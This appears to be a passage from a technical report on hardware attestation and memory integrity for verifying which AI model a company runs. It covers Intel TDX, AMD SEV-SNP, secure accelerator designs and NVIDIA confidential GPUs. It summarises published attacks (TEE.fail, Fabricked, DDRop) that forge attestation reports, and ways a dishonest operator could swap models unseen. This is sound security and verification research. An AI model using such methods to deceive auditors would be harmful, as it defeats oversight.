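The original SGX protected small programs, but a virtual machine can need hundreds of gigabytes. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a server TEE, attributes the 128–256 MB limit on enclaves to the performance overheads of SGX's protection. Intel's support page on SGX memory size gives a more specific reason: the integrity tree uses space on the chip and does not expand easily. When Intel replaced the tree with AES-XTS encryption in 3rd-generation Xeon processors, the protected memory grew from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor.

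The original engine kept 3 KB of counters on the chip for 96 MB of data. A tree with the same number of levels would need 16 MB of counters on the chip to cover 512 GB. Adding four levels would reduce this to 4 KB, but with no counters in the cache, the processor would need ten memory reads instead of six to deliver one block. In either design, the version numbers, MACs and counters would take up about 137 GB of memory outside the chip.

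AMD's table needs much less storage and far fewer updates than per-block version numbers would, because it tracks pages rather than individual writes. For 512 GB it needs about 134 million entries, one for every 64 blocks. An entry changes only when a page's owner or status changes, while a version number changes every time the processor writes its block back to memory.

Intel's cryptographic mode avoids the extra traffic by storing the MAC in bits that the memory sets aside for error correction, which travel with the data. Intel reports no additional bandwidth overhead and no loss of ordinary memory. However, this weakens error correction. With the common 8 check bits per 64 bits of data, a 64-byte block has 64 check bits, and a 29-bit MAC takes almost half of them. An operator of thousands of servers might reasonably prefer to keep those bits for repairing memory faults.

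The same trick cannot provide freshness, because an attacker could restore a version number stored in those bits along with the old data.

Intel also had a security argument for removing the tree. In SGX, access controls inside the processor separate enclaves from other software, and the memory encryption engine protects against physical attacks. Removing the tree therefore barely weakened protection against a malicious hypervisor, the attacker cloud customers worried about most, but it did weaken protection against attackers with physical access to the server.

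### A measurement held in memory

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes how TDX keeps the launch measurement in memory. The TDX module records the measurement when a virtual machine starts and stores it in that machine's control structure, which is encrypted in memory outside the processor. When the virtual machine requests a report, perhaps weeks later, the module includes the stored measurement, and the report is then signed.

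A valid signature therefore shows which measurement the module found when it made the report. To treat it as the launch measurement, the verifier has to assume that nobody changed those few bytes between launch and the report. If someone did, the device signs a false report with a genuine key, and the certificate chain and challenge checks still pass.

SEV-SNP has a similar dependency. Its ownership table is stored in system memory, according to *AMD Memory Encryption* in the Linux kernel documentation, and the whole system shares one table, according to Singh's slides for AMD. AMD's security processor also keeps its records about each virtual machine in memory pages, which the table marks as closed to other software. An error in the table can therefore expose the records used for an attestation report as well as a customer's data.

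Both designs also depend on each address leading to the memory the processor expects. Before a machine can turn on TDX, its firmware checks the memory layout against known-good configurations to make sure that no protected location can also be reached through an unprotected address. The firmware then locks the settings.

On an AI developer's server, this data is a better target for an attacker than the model. Weights hardly change during inference, so the attacker has few old versions to restore. The measurement is only a few dozen bytes long, and an attacker who changes it can pass off one program as another.

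### Three published breaks

Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers disclosed three attacks that bear on these guarantees:

- **TEE.fail, October 2025:** the confidentiality of encrypted memory, including secret keys, failed on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with current DDR5 memory, as SecurityWeek reported.
- **Fabricked, April 2026:** the integrity of protected memory failed on AMD SEV-SNP servers, confirmed on Zen 5 processors, and Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious host could also forge attestation reports.
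- **DDRop, September 2026:** freshness failed on Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, and on TDX De Meulemeester and colleagues obtained a valid report with a forged launch measurement in both integrity modes.

TEE.fail leaked signing keys without needing to change any data. This still matters to a verifier, because anyone who extracts a device's signing key can sign a report for any measurement without running the program. The attack also broke the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

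Fabricked needed only software, so it fell inside AMD's threat model, and AMD fixed it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for four series of server processors, all released in November and December 2025, before the public disclosure. It also gives the minimum firmware level that a verifier can require in an attestation report. Older firmware cannot produce a valid report showing that level, because the signing key depends on the firmware version. A regulator would still have to treat archived reports from lower levels as unproven.

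Fixing that flaw did not settle the matter: in September 2026, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only break of SEV-SNP that again allowed forged reports.

DDRop is harder to fix because the hardware itself lacks a freshness check. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the researchers' view that a simple software patch is not feasible. It also describes the effect as more limited on SEV-SNP than on TDX.

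### When the prover owns the machine

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), kept its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. SC Media reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

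AMD and Intel had both said in advance that their protections did not cover physical replay. AMD's 2020 white paper excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, on the grounds that they are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. Intel traces its exclusion to a 2021 paper on SGX for servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of that paper.

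The exclusion is defensible for ordinary cloud customers. A large provider guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. A technician who tampered with a server would risk dismissal or prosecution and would usually gain little from one customer's data.

However, AMD's stated reason for it has become much weaker. The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting labour and development. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the designs and say that someone can install the device in minutes. The attack needs physical access only for the installation, and then runs entirely in software.

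In the opening case, a guarded building could hide an attack from the verifier, because the company that claims to run the audited model also owns the server, hires the technicians and controls the door. The company can take as long as it likes, practise on spare machines and remove the evidence before an inspection. It also has a motive, because a forged measurement would let it run a cheaper or unapproved model while its reports showed the audited one.

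TDX's cryptographic mode does not close this gap. Its MAC helps when a cloud provider attacks a customer's virtual machine, which has a different key from the attacker's, but a dishonest prover attacks its own virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged the measurement of a virtual machine that the attacker had launched, and found that cryptographic mode did not prevent it.

Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how the platform behind it is physically protected. It suggests that owners can help by showing which platform certificates they hold, so that a customer can tell whose servers produced the report. This helps a customer who wants to know whether a trusted cloud provider runs the machine, but if the certificate belongs to the prover, it only confirms that the prover has physical access.

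A TDX or SEV-SNP report still makes fraud harder for some adversaries, such as an employee who has administrator rights but cannot get into the server room. If the adversary owns the server, the verifier needs separate assurance about the hardware, for example from an independent company that hosts the server or from inspectors who can detect tampering. An independent host does not help if a government forces it to cooperate, and in a treaty between states, that government could be the prover. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach a machine.

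The vendors sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD released mitigations for the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though the attack requires physical access and lies outside the SEV-SNP threat model. A firmware update can fix a firmware fault, but it cannot easily give a memory controller storage for the billions of version numbers used to check freshness.

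AMD's newly announced tamper-resistant hardware does not fill the gap either. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that the Versal TR devices have a second die bonded to the back of the chip, with sensors that detect physical attacks. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027. The devices are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and networking, not the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Their sensors guard the chip itself, so they don't detect stale data that arrives from outside it.

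*SecScale* proposes a way to restore replay protection for server-sized memory. Its design replaces the single tree of counters with many smaller trees of MACs and lets the processor use data before the check has finished. As in the MIT designs, any signature would have to wait until the earlier checks had passed.

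## Neural-network accelerators that compute version numbers from the schedule

An ordinary processor has to store a version number for each block of memory because it cannot predict when a program will write there. A neural network usually performs the same operations in the same order for every input, so an AI accelerator can compute each block's version number from the schedule, the planned order of those operations. Unlike Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, it can then detect stale data, and it does so without storing version numbers or a hash tree.

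*MGX* reduces the idea to two requirements. When the chip writes to an address, it must use a version number it has never used there under the same key. Otherwise an old block could pass the check. When the chip reads from an address, it must use the number from the latest write there, or the check would reject good data.

### A three-layer network

During inference, an accelerator's memory mainly holds weights, which stay fixed, and activations, which are intermediate results that each layer writes for the next layer to read. The chip overwrites the activations repeatedly.

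MGX uses two counters on the chip. The model counter goes up when the chip loads a new model, and serves as the version number of all the weights. The input counter goes up with each new input, and the chip combines it with a layer number to get the version number of the activations.

Suppose a chip has loaded its first model and receives its fifth input. To save space, it alternates between two areas of memory, A and B:

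| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Input arrives | | Area A, version 5.1 |
| Layer 1 | Weights, version 1; area A, version 5.1 | Area B, version 5.2 |
| Layer 2 | Weights, version 1; area B, version 5.2 | Area A, version 5.3 |
| Layer 3 | Weights, version 1; area A, version 5.3 | Area B, version 5.4 |

Suppose address 40, in area A, holds 7 when the input arrives and 9 after layer 2. If an attacker restores the 7 before layer 3 reads it, the old tag is `MAC(K, 7, 40, 5.1)`, but the chip computes `MAC(K, 7, 40, 5.3)` and finds a mismatch. A block saved at the same point during the fourth input has version 4.3, so it fails too. The chip does not need to store 5.3 for this block, because the 5 is in a register and the 3 follows from the layer it is running.

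The model counter also handles the case where a second model is loaded at the same addresses under the same key. The first model's blocks have version 1, but the chip now checks for version 2.

The counters are unlikely to run out. If 8 bits of a 64-bit version number identify the layer, a chip can process 2^56 inputs before it needs a new key. At a million inputs per second, that would take more than 2,000 years.

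Training changes the weights at every step, so the model counter goes up with each update. The chip also writes gradients, which are used to adjust the weights. Each set of gradients can share a version number with the matching activations because the two are stored at different addresses.

### GuardNN and TNPU

The Cornell University group that developed MGX also designed a complete secure accelerator around the same idea. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a chip whose security does not depend on anything outside it, including the host, the ordinary processor that sends it instructions. The chip keeps counters for inputs, for weight updates, and for activation writes since the last input arrived.

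GuardNN's chip generates the version numbers for writes, but the untrusted host supplies part of the number for each read of activations. This lets a compiler rearrange the work without the chip tracking it. A wrong number does not endanger privacy, because the data decrypts to garbage, but it can compromise integrity. A dishonest host could restore the old 7 at address 40 and give the chip version 5.1 for the read, and the MAC check would pass.

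*TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST, describes a design for neural processing units (NPUs) that share a chip and memory with an ordinary processor, as in phones and cars. The design keeps version numbers in software. A program in a processor enclave tracks one version number for each tensor (an array of numbers such as a layer's output) and passes it to the NPU with every load or store.

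Some tensors do not fit in the NPU's on-chip memory, so the program splits them into tiles with separate version numbers. In a matrix multiplication with four output tiles, the first may reach version 2 while the others are still at 0. Once the NPU has updated every tile the same number of times, the program merges the four numbers back into one.

A conventional hash tree protects the 128 MB region of memory that holds the table of version numbers. The table takes up 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most, so the NPU adds very little to the tree's workload. However, a verifier has to trust more software than with GuardNN. The enclave program and the NPU's driver both need attestation, which Lee and colleagues leave to the processor's existing mechanism.

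### GuardNN's signed record

With integrity protection on, GuardNN signs a record of what it computed:

1. At the start of a session, the accelerator clears its internal state, creates a new memory key and sets its counters to zero.
2. It imports the encrypted weights and input, and hashes both.
3. As it runs, it adds each instruction and its arguments to a running hash.
4. It signs the hashes of the input, output, weights and instruction sequence with a private key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip.

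For the regulator in the opening case, this is close to Alice's certificate in the MIT papers, because the hardware ties the output to the weights. The hashes are also in the accelerator's internal state, so replaying data in external memory would not replace them the way DDRop replaced TDX's launch measurement.

The instruction hash should also expose a host that supplies false version numbers, because the host sets them through an instruction. But the regulator can detect this only if it knows the correct sequence. The company could, for example, hand over the full list of instructions. The regulator would check the list against the signed hash, then step through it to confirm that each read uses the version number from the latest write. This would not require running the network, since the version numbers depend on the schedule, not the data.

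Integrity protection is optional in GuardNN. Whoever opens the session chooses whether to use it, and in this report's opening case that is the company. The accelerator hashes instructions only when the protection is on, so a regulator should reject any record without an instruction hash.

Signing took 4.8 milliseconds on the prototype's small microcontroller, or about 208 signatures per second. Hua and colleagues consider this time negligible, which is reasonable for VGG, a large image classifier that processed at most 28 images per second on the prototype. AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, reached 350 images per second, so the chip would have to sign its outputs in batches or use a faster signing unit.

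### How much data each MAC should cover

Once the version numbers and the tree are gone, MACs account for most of the remaining extra memory traffic. An 8-byte MAC adds 12.5% to a 64-byte block, about 1.6% to a 512-byte block and about 0.8% to a 1 KB block. TNPU uses 64-byte blocks, GuardNN uses 512-byte blocks, the amount its prototype writes at a time, and MGX uses 1 KB blocks.

Larger blocks reduce memory traffic for long reads but can increase it for short ones, because the chip has to read a whole block to check its MAC. If the accelerator needs 8 KB of consecutive data, starting at the beginning of a block, it reads 9,216 bytes including the MACs with 64-byte blocks and 8,320 with 512-byte blocks. If it needs only 96 bytes, it reads 144 bytes with the small blocks and 520 with the large ones.

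Tiling causes short reads like this. In a convolution, a common operation in image models, a small filter slides across an array of activations, and neighbouring tiles share data at their edges. The next layer may also divide the same array into differently shaped tiles. If a block straddles the edge of a tile, the accelerator may have to fetch and check it several times.

Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeDA*, choose the block size with SecureLoop, an earlier tool that searches for efficient schedules. The 2026 successor to SeDA, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, replaces the search with a formula. Along each dimension of the array, if two tiles have lengths `a` and `b` and overlap by `c`, the block length is

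`gcd(a − c, b − c, c)`

where `gcd` is the greatest common divisor. For example, suppose one tile covers columns 0 to 95 and another covers columns 64 to 127. Their lengths are 96 and 64, and they overlap by 32, so the block length is `gcd(64, 32, 32) = 32`. The first tile is then exactly three blocks wide, the second is two, and they share one whole block.

The formula can give very small blocks. A filter three columns wide that moves one column at a time makes neighbouring tiles overlap by two columns, so a block can be at most two columns wide. Unless the blocks are long in their other dimensions, storing a MAC for each would add a lot of traffic.

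### One MAC for a layer or a model

The accelerator can avoid storing all those block MACs by combining them. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) proposed an earlier secure NPU. Xuan and colleagues, who call it Securator, say it XORs the MACs of all the 32-byte blocks in a layer into one. They object that it doesn't account for overlaps between tiles or differences in tiling between layers.

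SeDA keeps the combined MAC but changes the blocks it covers. As a layer writes its output, the chip computes a MAC for each block and combines it into a running total, the layer MAC. When the next layer reads the data, the chip recomputes the block MACs, combines them again and compares the two totals. A layer MAC is a few bytes long, so the chip can store one for every layer.

Because the order of the blocks does not affect the total, an attacker may be able to rearrange them. Suppose the chip computes each MAC from the block's contents alone, and a layer's output consists of a 3 at address 40 and a 9 at address 41. If an attacker swaps the two blocks, the total does not change:

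`MAC(K, 3) ⊕ MAC(K, 9) = MAC(K, 9) ⊕ MAC(K, 3)`

The next layer then computes on scrambled data and the check passes. Xuan and colleagues call this a re-permutation attack. Their defence is to include each block's position in its MAC:

`MAC(K, 3, 40) ⊕ MAC(K, 9, 41) ≠ MAC(K, 9, 40) ⊕ MAC(K, 3, 41)`

The two totals now differ, unless they happen to match by chance. SeDA's MACs include the address, the version number, the layer number, the index of the feature map (one sheet of a layer's activations) and the block's index within the layer.

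SeDA has a third level, a model MAC that covers all the weights, and the 2026 design adds a MAC for each tile. The levels differ in where the chip can store the MACs and when it gets a result:

| Level | Where the MAC is stored | When the check finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Outside memory | As soon as the chip has read the block |
| Tile | Outside memory or on the chip | After the tile |
| Layer | Outside memory or on the chip | After the layer |
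| Model | On the chip | At the end of inference |

A chip that uses layer or model MACs starts computing on data before it has finished checking that data, so it has to wait for the check to finish before signing anything, as in the MIT designs.

Combining MACs by exclusive-or also requires the chip to count each block exactly once. If the chip reads a block twice and includes both MACs, they cancel out, and the total no longer matches. Leaving out the second MAC would be unsafe, because an attacker on the memory bus could return the correct data the first time and altered data the second. The chip must either keep the block in on-chip memory between the two uses or check the second read separately.

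### Simulated results and one hardware prototype

Xuan and colleagues simulated two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU, a server chip, and the other on the NPU in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone processor. They ran 13 networks, including image classifiers, a speech recogniser, a recommendation model and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They set the protected memory at 16 GB and compared SeDA with an unprotected accelerator, an SGX-style hash tree and MGX. With 64-byte blocks on the server chip, the tree added 30% to memory traffic and MGX added 12.51%. SeDA added 0.12%, even though this test kept its layer MACs in outside memory.

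The table gives the average slowdowns and the extra energy for memory access. The 2026 paper added the energy figures. It repeats SeDA's slowdown and traffic figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

| Protection | Data per MAC | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, phone | Extra memory energy, server | Extra memory energy, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style tree | 64 bytes | 22.04% | 21.10% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
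| SGX-style tree | 512 bytes | 8.49% | 5.84% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.93% | 10.95% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.28% | 2.90% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA and its successor | One layer | Under 1% | Almost none | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

The traffic figures for 512-byte blocks are harder to interpret. Both papers give 3.59% for MGX on the server chip and describe it as a reduction. If it is a reduction in percentage points, MGX still added about 8.9% to traffic, which agrees with the energy figure. If 3.59% is the overhead that remained, it is more than twice the 1.6% that the MACs alone would add. Extra reads from badly aligned blocks could account for the rest.

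This comparison probably makes MGX look worse than it would in practice, because MGX matches the block size to the accelerator's transfers. In *MGX*'s simulations, which used 1 KB blocks, extra traffic during inference averaged 0.8%, almost exactly what the MACs alone would add, compared with 29.0% for the tree. The simulations used four image classifiers, and *MGX* only approximated training from the inference results because there was no open-source training accelerator to simulate.

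The 2020 version of *MGX* reported a slowdown of less than 1%. The 2022 version, which covered a wider range of benchmarks, reported an average of 4% for neural networks, compared with 28% for conventional protection.

GuardNN's figure is probably similar. Hua and colleagues simulated nine networks on a model of Google's first TPU and report an average inference overhead of 1.05%. But elsewhere in the paper they describe VGG's slowdown factor of 1.05 as 5%, so the average is probably also a factor, which would make the overhead 5%. The Intel-style tree slowed inference by 25% in the same simulation.

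TNPU has the smallest gain. On 14 workloads, a conventional tree slowed simulated small and large NPUs by 21.1% and 17.3%. TNPU improved on the tree's performance by 10.0% and 7.5%, so much of the overhead remained. TNPU's 64-byte blocks are a likely reason.

Only GuardNN ran on physical hardware. Its prototype used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and encrypted memory but did not check its integrity. The overhead was at most 3.1%. The FPGA could not securely attest its own configuration, so the prototype was mainly a functional demonstration. The integrity results for all these designs come from simulation, and none of the papers reports a manufactured chip.

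The simulated chips were also slow by current standards. SeDA's server chip had a memory bandwidth of 20 GB/s, and an accelerator that reads 3 TB/s would need encryption and MAC hardware about 150 times as fast. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small encryption engines would be enough for the first TPU, adding 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. By the same figures, 3 TB/s would take roughly 24,000 engines, occupying 75 square millimetres and drawing 93 watts. Those figures are for an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process. A modern one would reduce both the area and the power, but the increase would still be noticeable.

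### Caches that grow

The benchmarks for GuardNN and SeDA include transformers, but no language model generating a long answer. Such a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The accelerator stores data about earlier tokens in a cache, adds an entry for each new token, and usually reads the whole cache at every step.

*MGX* allows any pattern of reads, however irregular, because reads never change a version number. Writes can come in any order if each address receives at most one write per version number. The chip can also skip writes if nothing reads the skipped locations later.

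A growing cache mostly meets these conditions, because each entry has its own address and the chip writes it once per conversation. A problem arises when a block holds more than one entry. Suppose each entry is 256 bytes and each block is 512. The first token fills half the block, and the second makes the chip write the whole block again. If the version number is only the conversation number, both writes use the same one. An attacker could then restore the half-filled block, and the integrity check would not detect that the second token's entry was missing. Adding the token number to the version number would fix this, since the chip can calculate which token last changed each block.

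Longer version numbers are practical. A model with 80 layers that generates 10,000 tokens runs 800,000 layer steps, which 20 bits can count. In a 64-bit version number, the other 44 bits would be enough to number about 17 trillion conversations.

Servers complicate this by handling many conversations at once. When one conversation ends, the server gives its memory to another, in an order that depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are. The fixed schedule then no longer determines the version numbers, so the chip needs a table with one number for each page of cache memory. For 80 GB of memory with 2 MB pages, a table of 8-byte numbers would take about 320 KB, which would fit easily on a large accelerator. With 64 KB pages, it would take about 10 MB, a significant part of the accelerator's on-chip memory.

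Layer MACs also work with a growing cache. The chip folds the MAC of each new block into the total and can check that total when it reads the whole cache at the next step. A model that reads only part of its cache at each step would need a separate MAC for each part.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The choice depends on the data, so nobody can predict which weights the accelerator will read. This does not affect MGX's version numbers, because the weights do not change and all have the same version number.

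The activations need more care because the accelerator typically collects the tokens for each expert in a buffer, and some buffers will be only partly full. If it reads all of a partly full buffer, the check raises a false alarm because the unused part still carries an old version number. The accelerator must either read only the part it filled or write zeros to the rest.

*MGX* tested a milder form of data-dependent access, called dynamic pruning, in which the network skips some activations depending on the input. In one test on the image classifier ResNet-50, the number of activation accesses ranged from 1.94 million to 2.24 million per image, and the version numbers still worked. This test emulated the encryption in software and did not measure performance.

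SeDA's model MAC does not work for a mixture of experts, because checking it requires reading all the weights and the chip reads only the chosen experts. SeDA would need a separate MAC for each expert. A model with 60 layers of 256 experts would need 15,360 MACs, or about 123 KB at 8 bytes each, which could still fit on the chip.

GuardNN's signed record is the harder problem. The host decides which operations the accelerator runs, but it cannot read the router's choice because the data is encrypted. If the accelerator revealed the choice, the instruction sequence would vary with the input, and no single reference hash would match every run. A dishonest host could also ignore the router and send every token to the same few experts, which would need less memory. Every version number would still be correct, and the weights' hash would still match the audited model, so the regulator could detect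 the fraud only by recomputing the router's choices. GuardNN would avoid both problems with an instruction that made the accelerator load whichever experts its own router chose, because the instruction sequence would then be the same for every input.

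## NVIDIA confidential GPUs and the hashing of model weights

A company can already buy or rent an NVIDIA GPU with a confidential mode, whereas nobody sells an accelerator built like GuardNN or SeDA. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. The mode extends a protected virtual machine on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP server to include the GPU. The GPU checks data as it arrives from the CPU, but NVIDIA's documents describe no check on what the GPU later reads from its own memory.

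### Encrypted links

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data reaches the GPU through a shared area of memory called the bounce buffer. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU, encrypts the data with AES-GCM, which also produces a tag like a MAC, and writes the result to the buffer. The GPU copies the data from there, decrypts it and checks the tag. The hypervisor can read only encrypted data in the buffer, and if it changes that data, the check fails.

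The link also provides freshness, meaning that it detects replayed messages. Each end counts the messages and uses its own count as the initialisation vector (IV) for encryption. If an attacker records message 5 and sends it again, the GPU's count has already moved to 6, so it decrypts with 6 as the IV and the tag does not match. Neither end has to store a list of version numbers, as it would for memory, because each message crosses the link once and in order.

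Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, but the GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper machine do not. Large models often run across several GPUs, so on Hopper someone with access to the circuit board could in principle read or change activations as they move between GPUs.

### Plaintext in HBM

Inside the GPU, confidential mode relies on isolation. The GPU sets aside a protected region of HBM and blocks the CPU and other GPUs from reading or writing it. It also disables the debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic health information.

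Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but never state that the GPU encrypts HBM or checks its integrity. Their mention of keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories" is ambiguous. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding a model's layout in GPU memory, describes weights on Hopper and Blackwell as plaintext in HBM, with hardware controlling who may read them. It gives speed as the reason for leaving them unencrypted, since a GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model.

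Some papers contradict this. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the Blackwell B100 encrypts its HBM, but no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time, so the claim did not come from a test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that model weights stay encrypted and integrity-protected in GPU memory. However, their paper measures speed and explicitly assumes that the security guarantees hold.

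According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the GPU package. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with HBM most likely isolate that memory but neither encrypt it nor check it with a MAC. The white paper does not cover generations after Blackwell.

The argument for leaving HBM unchecked is that an attacker has no socket or exposed memory bus where they could attach a device like the one in DDRop. The H100's processor and its 80 GB of HBM share a single package, and the layers of each memory stack connect through the silicon itself. Yang and Jog's *LÆGIS* lists several research designs that make the same assumption, and reports that NVIDIA treats attacks on HBM as hypothetical and excludes them from its threat model.

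Yang and Jog also consider Rowhammer, an attack in which software reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Researchers have demonstrated it on a GPU with GDDR6 memory, which sits outside the GPU package, but Yang and Jog found no public demonstration on a server GPU with HBM.

If someone found a way to change the contents of HBM, no MAC would expose the tampering. The packaging makes such changes much harder than tapping a server's memory bus. But NVIDIA treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, and a prover that owns thousands of GPUs has enough to ruin some while learning how to open the package.

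### One report at start-up

The verifier needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing vendor, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a sequence like this:

1. The GPU boots, checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, and hashes that firmware.
2. The GPU and the driver exchange values from which both can compute a secret session key. The GPU signs its firmware measurement together with these values, which ties the report to that connection.
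3. The driver checks the GPU's evidence, either on the spot or through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. If the check succeeds, programs can start running on the GPU.

NVIDIA fuses the private signing key into the chip during manufacture. NVIDIA says its service checks the GPU's report, combined with the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements, against known-good reference values. The model's owner can then release the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA calls this exchange "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage because attestation adds no delay to individual requests.

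The firmware part of the report remains valid until the GPU is reset, because the hardware blocks firmware changes until then. However, this part does not show which model is loaded. Suppose the company in the opening case starts its server at 9:00 with the audited model and obtains a valid report. At 10:00, the program in the virtual machine loads a cheaper model into the same GPU. A new GPU report at 10:05 would show the same firmware as the 9:00 report. The verifier can rule out this swap only by knowing that the measured program in the virtual machine never loads another model.

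The GPU's attestation report depends on the condition of its memory hardware, but not on the model weights stored there. When technicians repair certain Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty HBM channel, the measurements change, and NVIDIA warned that attestation could then fail with some driver versions.

The confidential mode also removes some ways of monitoring a run. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because they could leak information about private data. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard profiler also automatically disables its tracing of GPU programs. A verifier might have used these counters and traces to detect that the workload had changed.

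The virtual machine is a weak point in the combined report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, counts the virtual machine as a critical part of what the user must trust because it has full privileges to configure the GPU. When TEE.fail broke the CPU's protection, GPU attestation failed too. An attacker who forges the virtual machine's measurement, as in DDRop, could likewise pair a false CPU report with a genuine GPU report.

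Outsiders also have trouble checking the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), presenting the same study, say the obstacles include proprietary components and undocumented functions.

### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA measured its own B300 GPUs running Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode, but performance fell by 2% or less in only two of its fourteen test settings. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested B200 GPUs in a single server. The only difference between paired runs was whether confidential mode and TDX were on or off.

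| Source | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, vendor's own test | Qwen3.5, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA, vendor's own test | Qwen3.5, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
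| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

NVIDIA's figures are plausible when compared with the independent ones, but both sets depend on software tuned for confidential mode. The performance loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight GPUs, it rose to about 14% for MiniMax-M2.7 when answers were only 256 tokens long.

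Much of the slowdown comes from starting work on the GPU. The CPU launches each kernel, a small GPU program that might do a single matrix multiplication, by sending a command. In confidential mode the command crosses an encrypted channel, and the time to send it rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The extra 12 microseconds are the same for any kernel, so they nearly double the total time for one that runs for 10 microseconds but add only about 0.1% for one that runs for 10 milliseconds.

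A language model can need hundreds of short launches for each step of text generation. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial step with 181 launches, and confidential mode slowed it from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. That is about 20 extra microseconds per launch, so 12 microseconds is better treated as a minimum. On an eight-GPU system, they measured a slowdown of about 31 microseconds per launch. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with one command, confidential mode raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

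Transfers from the CPU are slow because the CPU encrypts them in software, using about one core per GPU. Large transfers reached about 10 GB/s. Transfers of 4 KB reached 0.13 GB/s, because setting up the encryption takes several microseconds for each one. In a separate test, the speed of copying data to the GPU fell from 51.6 GB/s to 3.5 GB/s.

The weights cross this link only once if they fit in HBM, but the GPU has to send each newly chosen token back to the CPU. Normally it computes the next step during that copy. In confidential mode the standard software waited for the copy to finish, which caused the 34–39% loss on Qwen3-8B. Moving the copy to a separate worker removed most of the delay.

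NVLink encryption also reduces bandwidth when several GPUs are used. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for operations in which all the GPUs exchange data, but their measurements, such as a drop from 185 to 156 GB/s, imply 13–16%.

The GPU's calculations barely slowed down. This is consistent with the GPU reading plaintext from HBM without checking it, but a fast encryption engine could also add little delay. If the GPU doesn't check what it reads, these overheads are hard to compare with those of MGX or SeDA, which include a check on everything the accelerator reads from memory.

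### Data that does not fit in HBM

NVIDIA's unified virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the GPU has by keeping some of its data in CPU memory and moving it to the GPU in pages when needed. In confidential mode, the driver must encrypt each page first. The initialization vector (IV) depends on the order of transfers, so the driver cannot encrypt a page until that page's place in the order is set, and the GPU has to wait.

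Yang and Jog, at the University of Virginia, instrumented the driver on a real H100 server with TDX. It encrypted pages at only about 1.3 GB/s, yet the driver was idle 87% of the time on average. Their design, LÆGIS, uses that idle time to encrypt pages in advance:

1. Each 2 MB block of data gets its own IV, made from a 19-bit identifier and a 77-bit value that starts at random. The CPU and GPU both keep a table of these IVs, and the GPU stores its copy in HBM.
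2. While the driver would otherwise be idle, the CPU encrypts pages that the GPU is likely to need soon, starting with those already in the queue of requests.
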